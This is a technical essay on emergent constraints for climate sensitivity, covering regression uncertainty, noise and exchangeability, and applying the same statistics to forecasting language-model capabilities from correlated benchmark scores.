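Researchers can easily think of a plausible mechanism after finding a correlation, and even one proposed in good faith may fail later tests. One early idea was that a planet with a large temperature difference between summer and winter should also warm more when carbon dioxide rises, because both are responses to a change in heating. The correlation between this seasonal difference and ECS was 0.40 across 17 models from the first CMIP generation, −0.36 in CMIP3 and 0.35 in CMIP5. All three correlations are weak enough to be accidents of small samples, and the explanation sounds just as reasonable for CMIP3, even though the correlation there is negative.

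An explanation is worth more if it could easily have failed. Hall and Qu's account of snow implied a particular sign, a slope close to one, and where to look for the effect. The energy-balance theory implied a specific combination of two statistics, and because its assumptions were stated, Williamson and colleagues could find out which one failed in CMIP6. Saying only that a predictor is related to clouds rules out very little, because almost any strong predictor of ECS is.

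Insisting on a verified mechanism can also lead researchers to discard real constraints. Modelling centres save only some of their output, which may not include the quantities needed to trace a mechanism. Two of the predictors that Caldwell and colleagues examined require special cloud output, and only nine CMIP5 models had everything needed for the test. Both predictors had correlations stronger than 0.7 with ECS, but with nine models and no proposed explanation, nobody could say whether the relationships were real. In their review, Williamson and colleagues recommend keeping such constraints as candidates and asking modelling centres to save the missing output next time.

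Sometimes people have to make a decision before the physical mechanism is fully understood. For its 2013 report, the IPCC favoured climate models that reproduced four features of Arctic sea ice, including its average extent and recent decline. Under high emissions, these models lose nearly all their September ice about two decades earlier than the CMIP5 average. Researchers did not fully understand why models that reproduced these features lost ice earlier, but Hall and colleagues defend the choice because most of the climate models were visibly wrong about the present ice in ways that probably mattered. They would use partly confirmed constraints as long as each estimate comes with a statement of how likely it is to be right. This is reasonable for sea ice, where the models' errors are closely related to the target, but riskier for ECS, where many predictors are only distantly related to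 the target.

Even a mechanism that researchers have verified in every climate model may work differently on the Earth. Williamson and colleagues' review gives the example of rain that lands on leaves and evaporates before it reaches the soil. Many climate models underestimate this evaporation and overestimate water loss from the plants themselves, so the total looks right. Suppose a constraint used water loss from plants as its predictor. The relationship could be physical and hold in every model, but the Earth's measured value would be lower than the models' values for a reason unrelated to the target. Putting an accurate measurement into the regression would then give the wrong answer.

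## Why benchmark scores rise together

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Nobody can yet explain why in as much detail as physics can explain snow or clouds, but the correlations are clearly not accidents. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 12 tests across 591 language models and found that all 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. They had started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, but some of the remaining models were still related. Even if the 591 amounted to only 50 independent models, a correlation of 0.73 would be more than six standard deviations from zero on Fisher's scale.

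Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same pattern among major releases from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare, and all 28 correlations between pairs of them were positive, with an average of 0.82. People's scores on different mental tests are also positively correlated, but their average correlation is only 0.45 to 0.50.

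The simplest explanation is that larger and newer language models are better at nearly everything. Forecasters need to know why, because a regression that holds when models improve in one way may fail when they improve in another.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose two benchmark scores, X and Y, each have a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of training compute, C, and a correlation of 0.90 with each other. To find out whether they have anything else in common, an analyst can regress each score on C and correlate the residuals. The result is called the partial correlation, and a formula gives it directly:

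partial correlation = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²))

The numerator is 0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95, or −0.0025, and the denominator is 1 − 0.9025, or 0.0975, so the partial correlation is about −0.03. Among language models trained with the same compute, X is almost no help in predicting Y. But small errors in the correlations can change this result a lot. If the correlation between X and Y were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.18.

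X is still a good predictor of Y across the whole population. With all three quantities measured in standard deviations, the regression of Y on X has a slope of 0.90 and an R² of 0.81. If a developer raises C by one standard deviation, X rises by 0.95 on average, so the regression predicts that Y will rise by 0.86, while the actual rise is 0.95. The forecast is close even though X has no effect on Y, because compute raises both.

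Now suppose the developer raises X by one standard deviation without using more compute, perhaps by training on questions similar to the benchmark's. The regression predicts that Y will rise by 0.90 standard deviations, but Y doesn't change. If a standard deviation of Y is 20 percentage points, the forecast is 18 points too high. This error could not have been detected from the original data, because none of those models had improved in this way. A climate predictor that tracks ECS only because of how the models were tuned would fail for a similar reason, since tuning a model doesn't affect the real climate.

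### How much of the correlation comes from size

Real benchmarks have more in common than the two in this example, at least after a rough correction for size. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each score from the number of parameters, and the average correlation between the residuals was 0.48. So among models of similar size, those that do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others.

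The remaining correlation could come from compute, because parameter count is a poor measure of it. Developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Suppose that, in the example above, parameter count has a correlation of 0.7 with C and no other connection to the scores. Each score would then have a correlation of about 0.67 with parameter count. Correcting for parameter count would leave a partial correlation of 0.82 between X and Y, even though compute explains the whole relationship.

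Krakauer corrected for release date instead, using the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted the trend, the first principal component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. But correcting for date is also imperfect, because developers release small and large models in the same month.

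Model size and date clearly matter, but benchmark scores remain correlated after accounting for either one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size, using more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. The rest could come from better training data, more training or anything else that helps across many tasks. These causes are hard to separate with existing data because developers often improve several at once and disclose few of them.

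### One factor or several

Researchers have also tried to identify the shared cause by fitting latent factor models to benchmark scores. Psychologists developed this method, called factor analysis, to study human abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. Analysts can look for shared variation without assuming that language models think like people.

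The early studies used models that are now outdated, and they disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns reports that the study used 34 tasks but only 29 language models, and that its factor solution fitted poorly by the usual standards. Comprehension, the largest factor, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

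Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Fitting that structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. They settled on a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, plus a weaker factor for reading and knowledge. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count. It rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

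Later work mostly agrees that there is a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models and 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, but only by a small margin. The average error on held-out data was 0.21 for that structure and 0.22 for one with no general factor.

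The strength of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released over the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began tuning models for programming or building them to reason at length.

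Specialisation is plausible, but a simpler explanation is also plausible, which is that the later models may have been closer together in overall strength. In the example with X and Y, halving the standard deviation of C would reduce their correlation from 0.90 to about 0.7, and R² from 0.81 to about 0.5, even though each score still depended on compute exactly as before. A regression across weak and strong models can therefore fit very well but still predict poorly which of two leading models will do better.

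Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4. The negative average is therefore weak evidence for the trade-offs between abilities that it suggested. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. MATH and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had a correlation of 0.53. These pairs may reflect narrower groups of skills beneath the general trend, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

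### General ability, scale or overlapping tests

At least three things could produce a large first factor in a table of benchmark scores. Language models might have a general ability that they use on every test. More compute might improve many separate abilities at once. Or the tests might overlap, so that each one partly measures the same skills as the others.

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that people's scores on different tests correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of skills. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, equally variable and equally important, and each test draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests will share about 640 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 640/800, or 0.8. Factor analysis will then produce a strong general factor even though no general ability exists.

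Some benchmarks clearly overlap. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from MMLU, so they all had four-option questions. The three tests of specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, although one covered law and ethics and another health. After accounting for every factor, Hardy and colleagues also found that answers to some pairs of questions were still related. Developers also train language models on much of the same internet text, which adds another kind of overlap.

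The explanations make different predictions about new training. If there is a general ability, anything that improves it should raise scores on every test that uses it. If scale instead improves separate abilities, each may respond to a different ingredient of training. The second explanation is more consistent with the results of Cai and colleagues, who found that separate patterns for different skills described scaling better than a single overall law. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that, after they separated out the general factor, progress with scale on one benchmark could come with worse performance on another.

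They also measured how consistently scores rose with size across benchmarks, contributors and types of model. The slope of raw scores against size typically differed from its average by nearly as much as the average itself. The slope for the general factor was much more stable, so size predicts general strength more reliably than it predicts the score on any one test. This result doesn't establish whether the general factor is a single ability or an average of many.

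### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly, and more strongly than tests of different abilities do. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, there is little evidence that it measures mathematical ability in particular. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to.

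Kearns compared ways of extracting abilities from the BIG-Bench Hard scores. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked model size. Kearns's new version, the structured capabilities model, let parameter count influence the factors directly and linked the factors to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It split the dominant factor into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion created by scale.

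The comparison doesn't fully support this. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without parameter count. It divided the shared variation almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. All three factors in the structured model also still tracked size, so that model had not separated ability from scale.

Kearns next tested whether the abilities could predict scores on a new task. Each test left out one group of puzzles, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted a regression on the weakest 80% of models and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. This gave the following average squared errors, on a transformed scale:

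| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had the smallest average error, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that advantage came from one group of puzzles, about when events could have happened. Principal components beat parameter count much more clearly, doing better on all 19 groups. Other benchmark scores, whatever they measure, therefore contain useful information that parameter count does not.

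Another approach rates the questions instead of comparing the models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales and checked its ratings against human ones.

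For each of 15 language models, they then plotted the success rate against each demand and used the curve to score the model's ability on that scale. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand (4) exceeds its second ability (2). These scores do not depend on which other models are in the study, whereas factors do. When Krakauer added a single model, DeepSeek V3, the direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees.

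Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks also required abilities other than the ones they were meant to test, which is direct evidence of overlap. They also found that knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while training models to write out long chains of reasoning raised scores for logic and mathematics. This difference is hard to explain with a single ability or a single cause. It also means that a regression fitted to models that improved through size may not hold for models that improved through reasoning.

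The demand scores predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the question's text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. But the demand categories came from human psychology and earlier AI research, and some demands tend to occur together. A question rated high for logic may be hard for another reason that the scales don't capture.

### Comparing models with the same origin

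One way to hold the common cause fixed is to compare language models that different developers built from the same base model. These models share their initial training, so differences in their scores must come mainly from what developers did afterwards. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) identified the base models of 3,360 entries on a leaderboard with six benchmarks.

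One study calculated principal components separately for the descendants of eight common base models. Five groups had nearly the same pattern, but the descendants of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model differed clearly. The researchers also hid some of the scores for models based on Qwen2.5-14B, and estimated them more accurately from that model's other descendants alone than from the whole leaderboard. A regression across all models can therefore miss relationships that hold within one family.

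Jin and colleagues then tried to work out which abilities affect which. They assumed that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, with the same weights for every base model. They also assumed that the abilities influence one another in a fixed order, but that the strength of each influence can differ between base models. Those differences make it possible to narrow down the order. Using four base models, they inferred that general reasoning affects instruction-following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics.

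This result still depends on the assumptions, and part of it changed when the researchers added two smaller base models and repeated the analysis, according to a project post on the same work. The link from instruction-following to mathematics remained, but the first ability changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following.

The researchers also tested the more robust link by training three base models on about 500 instruction-following examples from the benchmark IFEval, and scores on the hardest MATH questions rose. This is better evidence than another correlation because the researchers changed the models. But the models may have learned to follow the instructions that come with a mathematics question, such as how to present the answer, and so lost fewer marks without getting better at mathematics.

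### What would count as a mechanism

An experiment of this kind could provide a reason to expect Y to change when X does, as the physics of snow does for Hall and Qu's constraint. Researchers would start with several copies of one base model and raise X in each with a different kind of training, such as more general text, worked solutions or practice at following instructions. Another copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated material, in case any extra training helps. Before running the harder test, they would use the regression to write down how much Y should rise in each copy.

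For example, if the slope is 0.9 and X rises by 10 points, Y should rise by about 9. If this happens however researchers raised X, then X probably measures something that Y depends on. If Y rises only with more general training, X is mainly a marker of scale, and forecasters should trust it only while developers keep improving models through general training. Researchers should also use the proposed mechanism to identify a test that will not improve. Otherwise a general gain in performance would look like confirmation, much as almost any predictor of ECS appears to confirm an explanation based on clouds.

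Jin and colleagues predicted the direction of the change in mathematics but not its size, so their experiment is preliminary. A follow-up could separate better mathematics from better presentation by grading the working as well as the final answer, or by accepting correct answers in any format.

AI researchers can experiment directly on the systems they study, while climate scientists can change the settings of a climate model but not the Earth's. Giving an existing model a little more training takes fairly little compute. Testing the effect of the initial training takes much more, because each copy has to be trained from scratch, so researchers would probably have to use small models. They would then need to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the effect on Y stayed the same, since training that helps a small model may do little for a larger one that already has the skill.

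## Measurement noise and the width of the prediction

Even a relationship with a well-tested mechanism gives a range for Y instead of a single value. Part of the range's width comes from the scatter of the climate models around the line. The line is also uncertain, because researchers estimate its height and slope from a few dozen points at most. An error in the slope matters more the further the new case lies from the average X. Finally, the range widens because nobody can measure the new case's X exactly.

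Schlund and colleagues use a standard formula for the variance of the prediction when X is known exactly:

σ²(x) = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

M is the number of climate models, xₘ is the value of X in model m, and x̄ is the average of these values. s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by M − 2. In the brackets, the 1 represents scatter about the line, 1/M represents uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope.

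For the five imaginary climate models, the squared residuals add up to 0.8, so s² is 0.8/3, or 0.27. At an X of 2.5, the three terms are 1, 0.2 and 0.025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57 °C around the estimate of 3.2 °C. At an X of 8, far outside the data, the last term rises to 2.5 and the standard deviation to 0.99 °C, even assuming the relationship is still linear there.

To include the error in the observed X, Schlund and colleagues average the prediction over all the values that the true X might have, given the measurement x₀:

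P(y | x₀) = ∫ P(y | x) P(x | x₀) dx

Here P(y | x) is a bell curve with variance σ²(x), centred on the line, and P(x | x₀) describes how plausible each true value of X is given the measurement x₀. If the line has slope b and the measurement has standard error σₓ, averaging over x adds about b²σₓ² to the variance of the prediction, so the same measurement error widens the prediction more when the line is steeper.

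The integral also requires an assumption about how plausible each value of X was before the measurement. Schlund and colleagues treat all values as equally plausible for simplicity. Because X and ECS are linearly related, this makes an initial ECS estimate near 8 °C as plausible as one near 4 °C. They note that starting from broad assumptions about the physical processes instead would shift the estimates somewhat lower.

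### The width of the temperature-variability constraint

Cox and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 °C came from an observed Ψ of 0.13. Williamson and Sansom give the observation a standard error of 0.016 and the residuals a standard deviation of 0.59 °C. With a slope of 12.06, the observational error contributes 12.06 × 0.016 = 0.19 °C. Independent errors combine through their squares:

√(0.59² + 0.19²) = 0.62 °C

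About 66% of a bell curve lies within 0.95 standard deviations of its centre. The 66% range is therefore 2.80 ± 0.59 °C, or about 2.2 to 3.4 °C, which matches the published range.

This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the line, which is small. With 16 climate models, the uncertainty in the line's height is 0.59/√16, or 0.15 °C. The slope has a standard error of 2.62, but the observed Ψ is only about 0.02 below the average, so the slope's uncertainty adds 0.05 °C.

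| Source of width | Contribution | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter about the line | 0.59 °C | 85% |
| Error in the observed Ψ | 0.19 °C | 9% |
| Height of the line | 0.15 °C | 5% |
| Slope of the line | 0.05 °C | 1% |
| **Total** | **0.64 °C** | |

A perfect temperature record would narrow the predicted range by only about 5%. Uncertainty in the slope would matter more if the Earth's Ψ were far from the model average. With an observed Ψ of 0.30, for example, it would contribute 0.39 °C to the uncertainty in the prediction.

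Scatter also dominates a recent constraint on the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, predicted it from the warming since 1975, using 31 CMIP6 models. They estimated 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. In case they had underestimated natural fluctuations in the observed temperatures, they multiplied that part of the error by 2.7, the largest factor derived from any of the climate models. The range widened only to 1.18 to 2.42 °C. The two ranges imply that natural fluctuations accounted for about 6% of the variance in the original estimate.

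The choice of temperature record had a larger effect on the central estimate than five more years of data. For the period up to 2019, Boardman and colleagues estimated 1.76 °C, whereas Nijsse and colleagues had estimated 1.68 °C in 2020. Boardman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to newer versions of the temperature records. Adding the years up to 2024, two of them record-breaking, raised the estimate by only 0.05 °C. An error bar calculated from one dataset doesn't cover differences between datasets. Schlund and colleagues used a single combination of datasets for their constraints and expected their ranges to be too narrow for this reason.

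### Noise in the climate models' own X

Two runs of the same climate model that start from slightly different weather will give different values of X and Y. Climate scientists call this internal variability. Noise in Y moves the points up and down, which adds scatter but does not change the slope on average. Noise in X moves the points sideways, which stretches the cloud of points and flattens the line. On average the fitted slope is

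true slope × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true X between climate models and N is the variance of the noise. The fraction V/(V + N) is called the reliability of X. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true differences, the reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and a true slope of 0.8 will look like 0.64. Averaging several runs of each climate model helps, because R runs divide N by R. With five runs the reliability rises to 0.95.

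The effect is different when X and Y share a starting point. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, used the present temperature of a place as X and its future warming as Y. If a run happens to be warm in the present period, its X is too high and its warming, measured from that period, is too low. Noise alone therefore produces a negative relationship. The expected slope is

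(true slope × V − N/R) / (V + N/R)

With V = 4, N = 1 and no true relationship, one run per climate model gives an average slope of −0.2, and five runs give −0.05. The formula from Sansom and colleagues is a weighted average of the true slope and −1, so the bias can also make a slope too steep, although they describe it as a pull towards zero. With the same V and N and one run per model, a true slope of −0.5 would give an average estimate of −0.6.

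Their solution is to fit the line to each climate model's underlying average climate, estimated from all its runs. They applied the method to Arctic winter temperatures, which vary a lot from year to year, using 50 runs of the recent past and 39 of the future from 13 climate models. Some of these models had only one run, but the method assumes that internal variability is similar across climate models, so those with several runs help to estimate the noise in the others. In some regions the constraint lowered the projected temperature by more than 2 °C, and where the relationship was strong it reduced the uncertainty by up to 30%.

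Extra runs matter less when X has little noise. Boardman and colleagues averaged temperatures over 11 years and used one run per climate model. They tried 10,000 random selections of runs, and the results hardly changed. Noise could still have flattened the slope, because it would do so by about the same amount, on average, in every selection. Nijsse and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that a method using all the runs gave nearly the same range as a simple regression on one run per model.

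More runs cannot remove a systematic error. Schlund and colleagues report that the usual 150-year method gives an ECS about 6% below the best estimate of the warming that climate models eventually reach, so a constrained estimate of 2.8 °C would correspond to about 3.0 °C at true equilibrium.

### Interpreting a noisy observation

Bowman and colleagues use a hierarchical model, which treats the true X as unknown and links it separately to the observation and to the future. The observation equals the true X plus an error, and the future Y depends on the true X through the regression. Before the measurement, the spread of the climate models describes what the true X might be. The estimate becomes

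estimate of Y = average Y + b × K × (observed X − average X)

Here K is again V/(V + N), where N is now the variance of the observational error, so a noisier observation moves the estimate less. If r is the correlation between X and Y, a fraction 1 − K r² of Y's original variance remains after the observation.

For snow albedo feedback, K is 0.97 because the measurement is precise. With a correlation of 0.86, the observation removes more than 70% of the variance, and the standard deviation falls from 0.317 to 0.170% per degree. The 95% range is −1.25 to −0.58% per degree.

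If the observational error were instead as large as the spread between climate models, K would be 0.5. The estimate would move only half as far from the average, and 63% of the variance would remain. Schlund and colleagues' approach treats every X as equally plausible at the start, so the same error would leave the full variance, and any larger error would make the constrained range wider than the ensemble's own. The hierarchical model prevents this, but only by assuming that the ensemble shows which values of X are plausible for the Earth.

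Bowman and colleagues write that Cox and colleagues left observational error out of their method. Williamson and Sansom interpret the method as including it, and they reproduced the published range using an error of 0.016. The disagreement hardly matters for Ψ, because the error adds so little to the width of the prediction.

### Combining several constraints

In 2020, Bretherton and Caldwell combined 11 proposed constraints by fitting a many-dimensional bell curve to ECS and all the predictors together. The curve describes how each predictor varies with ECS and with the other predictors. Given the observed values of the predictors, it yields a single range for ECS. With one perfectly measured predictor, the method reduces to ordinary regression.

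How much a second predictor adds depends on how strongly it is correlated with the first. Suppose two predictors each have a correlation of 0.6 with ECS. Either one alone reduces the standard deviation of ECS to 80% of its original value. If the predictors are related only through ECS, using both reduces it to 69%. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, using both reduces it only to 77%, because the second mostly repeats the information in the first.

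Combining predictors is also different from averaging their estimates, because the combined estimate can be higher than any of the separate ones when most constraints put ECS above average. For example, if the Earth is one standard deviation above average on both predictors, each alone puts ECS 0.6 standard deviations above average. Together they put it 0.88 above if they are related only through ECS.

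Bretherton and Caldwell tried two versions. One uses all the correlations between predictors, but it can fail when some predictors are nearly duplicates. For example, if two predictors have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with ECS and 0.95 with each other, their weights are 1.28 and −0.72, so the estimate depends heavily on a small difference between two similar measurements. The other version assumes that the predictors are related only through ECS. It is more stable with few climate models, but it can count the same evidence twice, which is a real risk because so many of the predictors track low clouds.

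Their allowance for overconfidence can discard a lot of information. In the example with two predictors related only through ECS, doubling the unexplained variance makes the pair only as informative as one predictor was before.

The version with all the correlations and no allowance for overconfidence gave an ECS of 4.1 ± 0.8 °C, where the margin is two standard deviations. The simpler version with a large allowance gave 4.0 ± 1.3 °C. An allowance for overconfidence cannot correct an error that several predictors share. Most of the 11 constraints gave an ECS above the average of the CMIP models, and if they did so for one mistaken reason, the centre of the combined range would be wrong.

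### Noise in benchmark scores

A benchmark score also has measurement error, because the questions are a sample of those the developers could have written. If a language model can answer 70% of all such questions and the test has 500, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. This error matters more when the language models' scores are close together.

| Language models compared | Spread of true scores | Reliability | A true slope of 0.9 looks like |
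|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong together | 20 points | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Frontier only | 3 points | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The flatter slope can be the right one to use. When a new frontier model takes the same test, the flatter line gives the best prediction from its score, because that score is just as noisy. A line fitted to weak and strong models together is too steep for comparing frontier models. Suppose one of them scores 3 points above the frontier average. On average, only about 2 of those points are real, so Y should be about 1.8 points higher, but the line fitted to the whole population predicts 2.7.

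The reliability of 0.68 is somewhat too low, because all the language models usually answer the same questions. If those questions are unusually hard, every score falls, which changes the height of the line but not its slope. If half of the sampling variance is shared like this, the reliability among frontier models is 0.81.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Repeating the test reduces this noise, just as extra runs of a climate model reduce internal variability. If this noise makes up half of the sampling variance, five runs would cut the standard error from 2.0 to 1.6 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 1.4, because the questions stay the same. With one run per model and no shared error, a test of frontier models 3 points apart would need about 2,100 questions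 to reach a reliability of 0.9.

Combining benchmarks is often easier than writing more questions. The average of eight 500-question tests has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which gives a reliability of 0.94 if the true averages still have a spread of 3 points. The principal components that Ruan and colleagues used have this practical advantage over any single benchmark.

Noise in the target also widens the prediction, since agent tests often have few tasks. At 50% success on 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If the residuals around a regression have a standard deviation of 6 points, then only √(36 − 25), or 3.3 points, comes from real differences between the language models' abilities and the regression line. In that case, adding tasks to the agent test would narrow the prediction more than finding a better predictor would.

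### Ceilings, guessing and test software

The same error in percentage points can correspond to very different errors in capability. On the S-shaped curve that links the index P to accuracy, one standard error at a score of 70% on 500 questions corresponds to 0.10 units of the index. At 98%, the standard error is only 0.6 points, but it corresponds to 0.32 units because the curve is so flat there. The short error bars on a nearly solved benchmark can therefore be misleading, since the scores provide little evidence about which model is stronger.

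Guessing has a similar effect at the low end of the scale, where the curve in Cai and colleagues' model flattens out at the guessing rate. A language model that scores 27% on a test of 500 four-option questions is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and one standard error in its score corresponds to a full unit of the index.

Their model can also be used to compare the actual noise with the noise from sampling questions. In the model, a score with mean μ has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ is a constant fitted for each benchmark. Sampling n independent questions would give a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n, so 1 + φ acts as an effective number of questions. If a 500-question benchmark had a φ of 49, its scores would vary around the predictions as much as scores on 50 independent questions. Sampling 500 questions would explain only a tenth of that variance, and the rest would have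 to come from other causes, such as specialised training or differences in how people ran the test.

The test harness, the software that presents the questions and marks the answers, can introduce such differences. One harness may show worked examples before each question, or accept an answer that another rejects because of its format. Prompt wording can also change the score. Suppose half the scores in a comparison come from a harness that adds 4 points. This adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, about as much as sampling the questions does, and lowers the reliability among frontier models from 0.68 to 0.52. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this noise, because the extra points don't average out.

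The public leaderboard that Cai and colleagues used reduces this problem by giving every model the same questions in the same order. Scores that developers publish themselves lack this safeguard, and if each developer uses its own harness, all the models in a family may have the same error.

### Related models counted as independent

The variance formula assumes that the points are independent, but climate models are not, as Schlund and colleagues acknowledge. Counting near-copies of a model separately makes the count M too large and the fitted line look more certain than it is. Sansom and colleagues, like Cox and colleagues, kept only one model from each modelling centre, which left them with 13 of more than 40.

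The data of Boardman and colleagues show how much one model family can affect the fit. The two climate models from the UK's Met Office, HadGEM3 and UKESM1, warmed the most since 1975, and UKESM1 is built on the physical core of HadGEM3. Of the 31 climate models, these two account for 44% of Σ(xₘ − x̄)², the sum that determines how precisely the data fix the slope. Refitting the line without them raises the slope from 1.46 to 1.65. The estimate of the transient response stays at about 1.8 °C because the observed warming is fairly close to the models' average. It would have moved much more if the observed warming had been near the edge of their range.

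The 77 language models that Ruan and colleagues studied came from 21 families, or about 3.7 models per family. If the residuals of two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models for estimating the height of the line is about

77 / (1 + 2.7 × 0.5) = 33

Adding new model families helps more than adding more sizes of the same family. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows while the number of models in each family stays fixed.

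Analysts should therefore test a regression by leaving out one whole family at a time, fitting the line to the others and predicting every model in the missing family. Splitting the models at random usually leaves some relatives of each test model in the fit, which is especially misleading for methods that estimate family effects. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.5 within families, such a method's error is about 6 points for a new family but falls towards 4.2 points as the fit includes more of a model's relatives.

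In their main split, Ruan and colleagues divided models by compute, which put Llama 2 7B in the fitting set and its larger relatives in the test set. This was a fair test of predicting larger models in known families, but a weaker test of predicting models in entirely new families. An outsider assessing a new developer's first model should therefore usually give a wider prediction range than a developer extending its own recipe.

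## Treating the real climate or the next language model as one more member

The Earth differs from the climate models in an ensemble much more than a new developer's language model differs from the others in a table of benchmark scores. Yet researchers who use the standard method assume that the Earth's Y relates to its X as if the Earth were another climate model, with the same scatter.

### Exchangeability

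The assumption behind this step is called exchangeability. Suppose two climate models have the same X, and nobody has yet seen their Y. They are exchangeable if swapping their names would change nobody's expectations:

P(y₁ = a, y₂ = b) = P(y₁ = b, y₂ = a)

for any values a and b. In a whole ensemble, the same must hold for every reshuffling of names among models with the same X. Williamson and Sansom describe this as indifference over labels.

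Assuming exchangeability is weaker than assuming independent random draws from one distribution. Tosses of a possibly biased coin are exchangeable because no toss is special, but they are not independent for someone who doesn't know the bias. After nine heads in ten tosses, a person who began by thinking every bias equally plausible should put the chance of another head at 83%. If that person already knew the bias, the ten tosses would provide no information about the next one. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the members of any exchangeable sequence that could be continued indefinitely behave like independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters. In a regression, these parameters are the slope, the intercept and the scatter.

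The stronger assumption is hard to defend for climate models, because modelling centres don't draw their models at random. Each team tries to build the most accurate model it can, so Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, adopt Parker's description of an ensemble as "a collection of best guesses". Williamson and Sansom also ask what a frequency distribution for the Earth's ECS could mean when there is only one Earth.

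Exchangeability avoids both problems because it describes what a person knows, not how the models came about. With the usual starting assumptions, it gives exactly the same prediction range as classical regression. But researchers who use that range for the Earth must still believe they know nothing, apart from X, that distinguishes the Earth from a climate model. Knowing that the Earth has processes the models lack is enough to break exchangeability, even for someone who can't tell whether those processes raise or lower Y.

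### Errors that all climate models share

Williamson and Sansom report that Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, dismissed treating the Earth as exchangeable with the models. The case against it is that all climate models rely on the same limited knowledge and face similar limits on computing, so they will all share some errors, as Sansom and colleagues put it.

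An older approach, "truth plus error", treats each climate model as the real climate plus its own error. If those errors were unrelated, averaging enough models would give the real climate to any desired precision. That is even less believable than treating the Earth as another model.

Rougier and colleagues proposed an alternative that they called coexchangeability. In its simplest form,

climate model i = M + Rᵢ

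Earth = M + U

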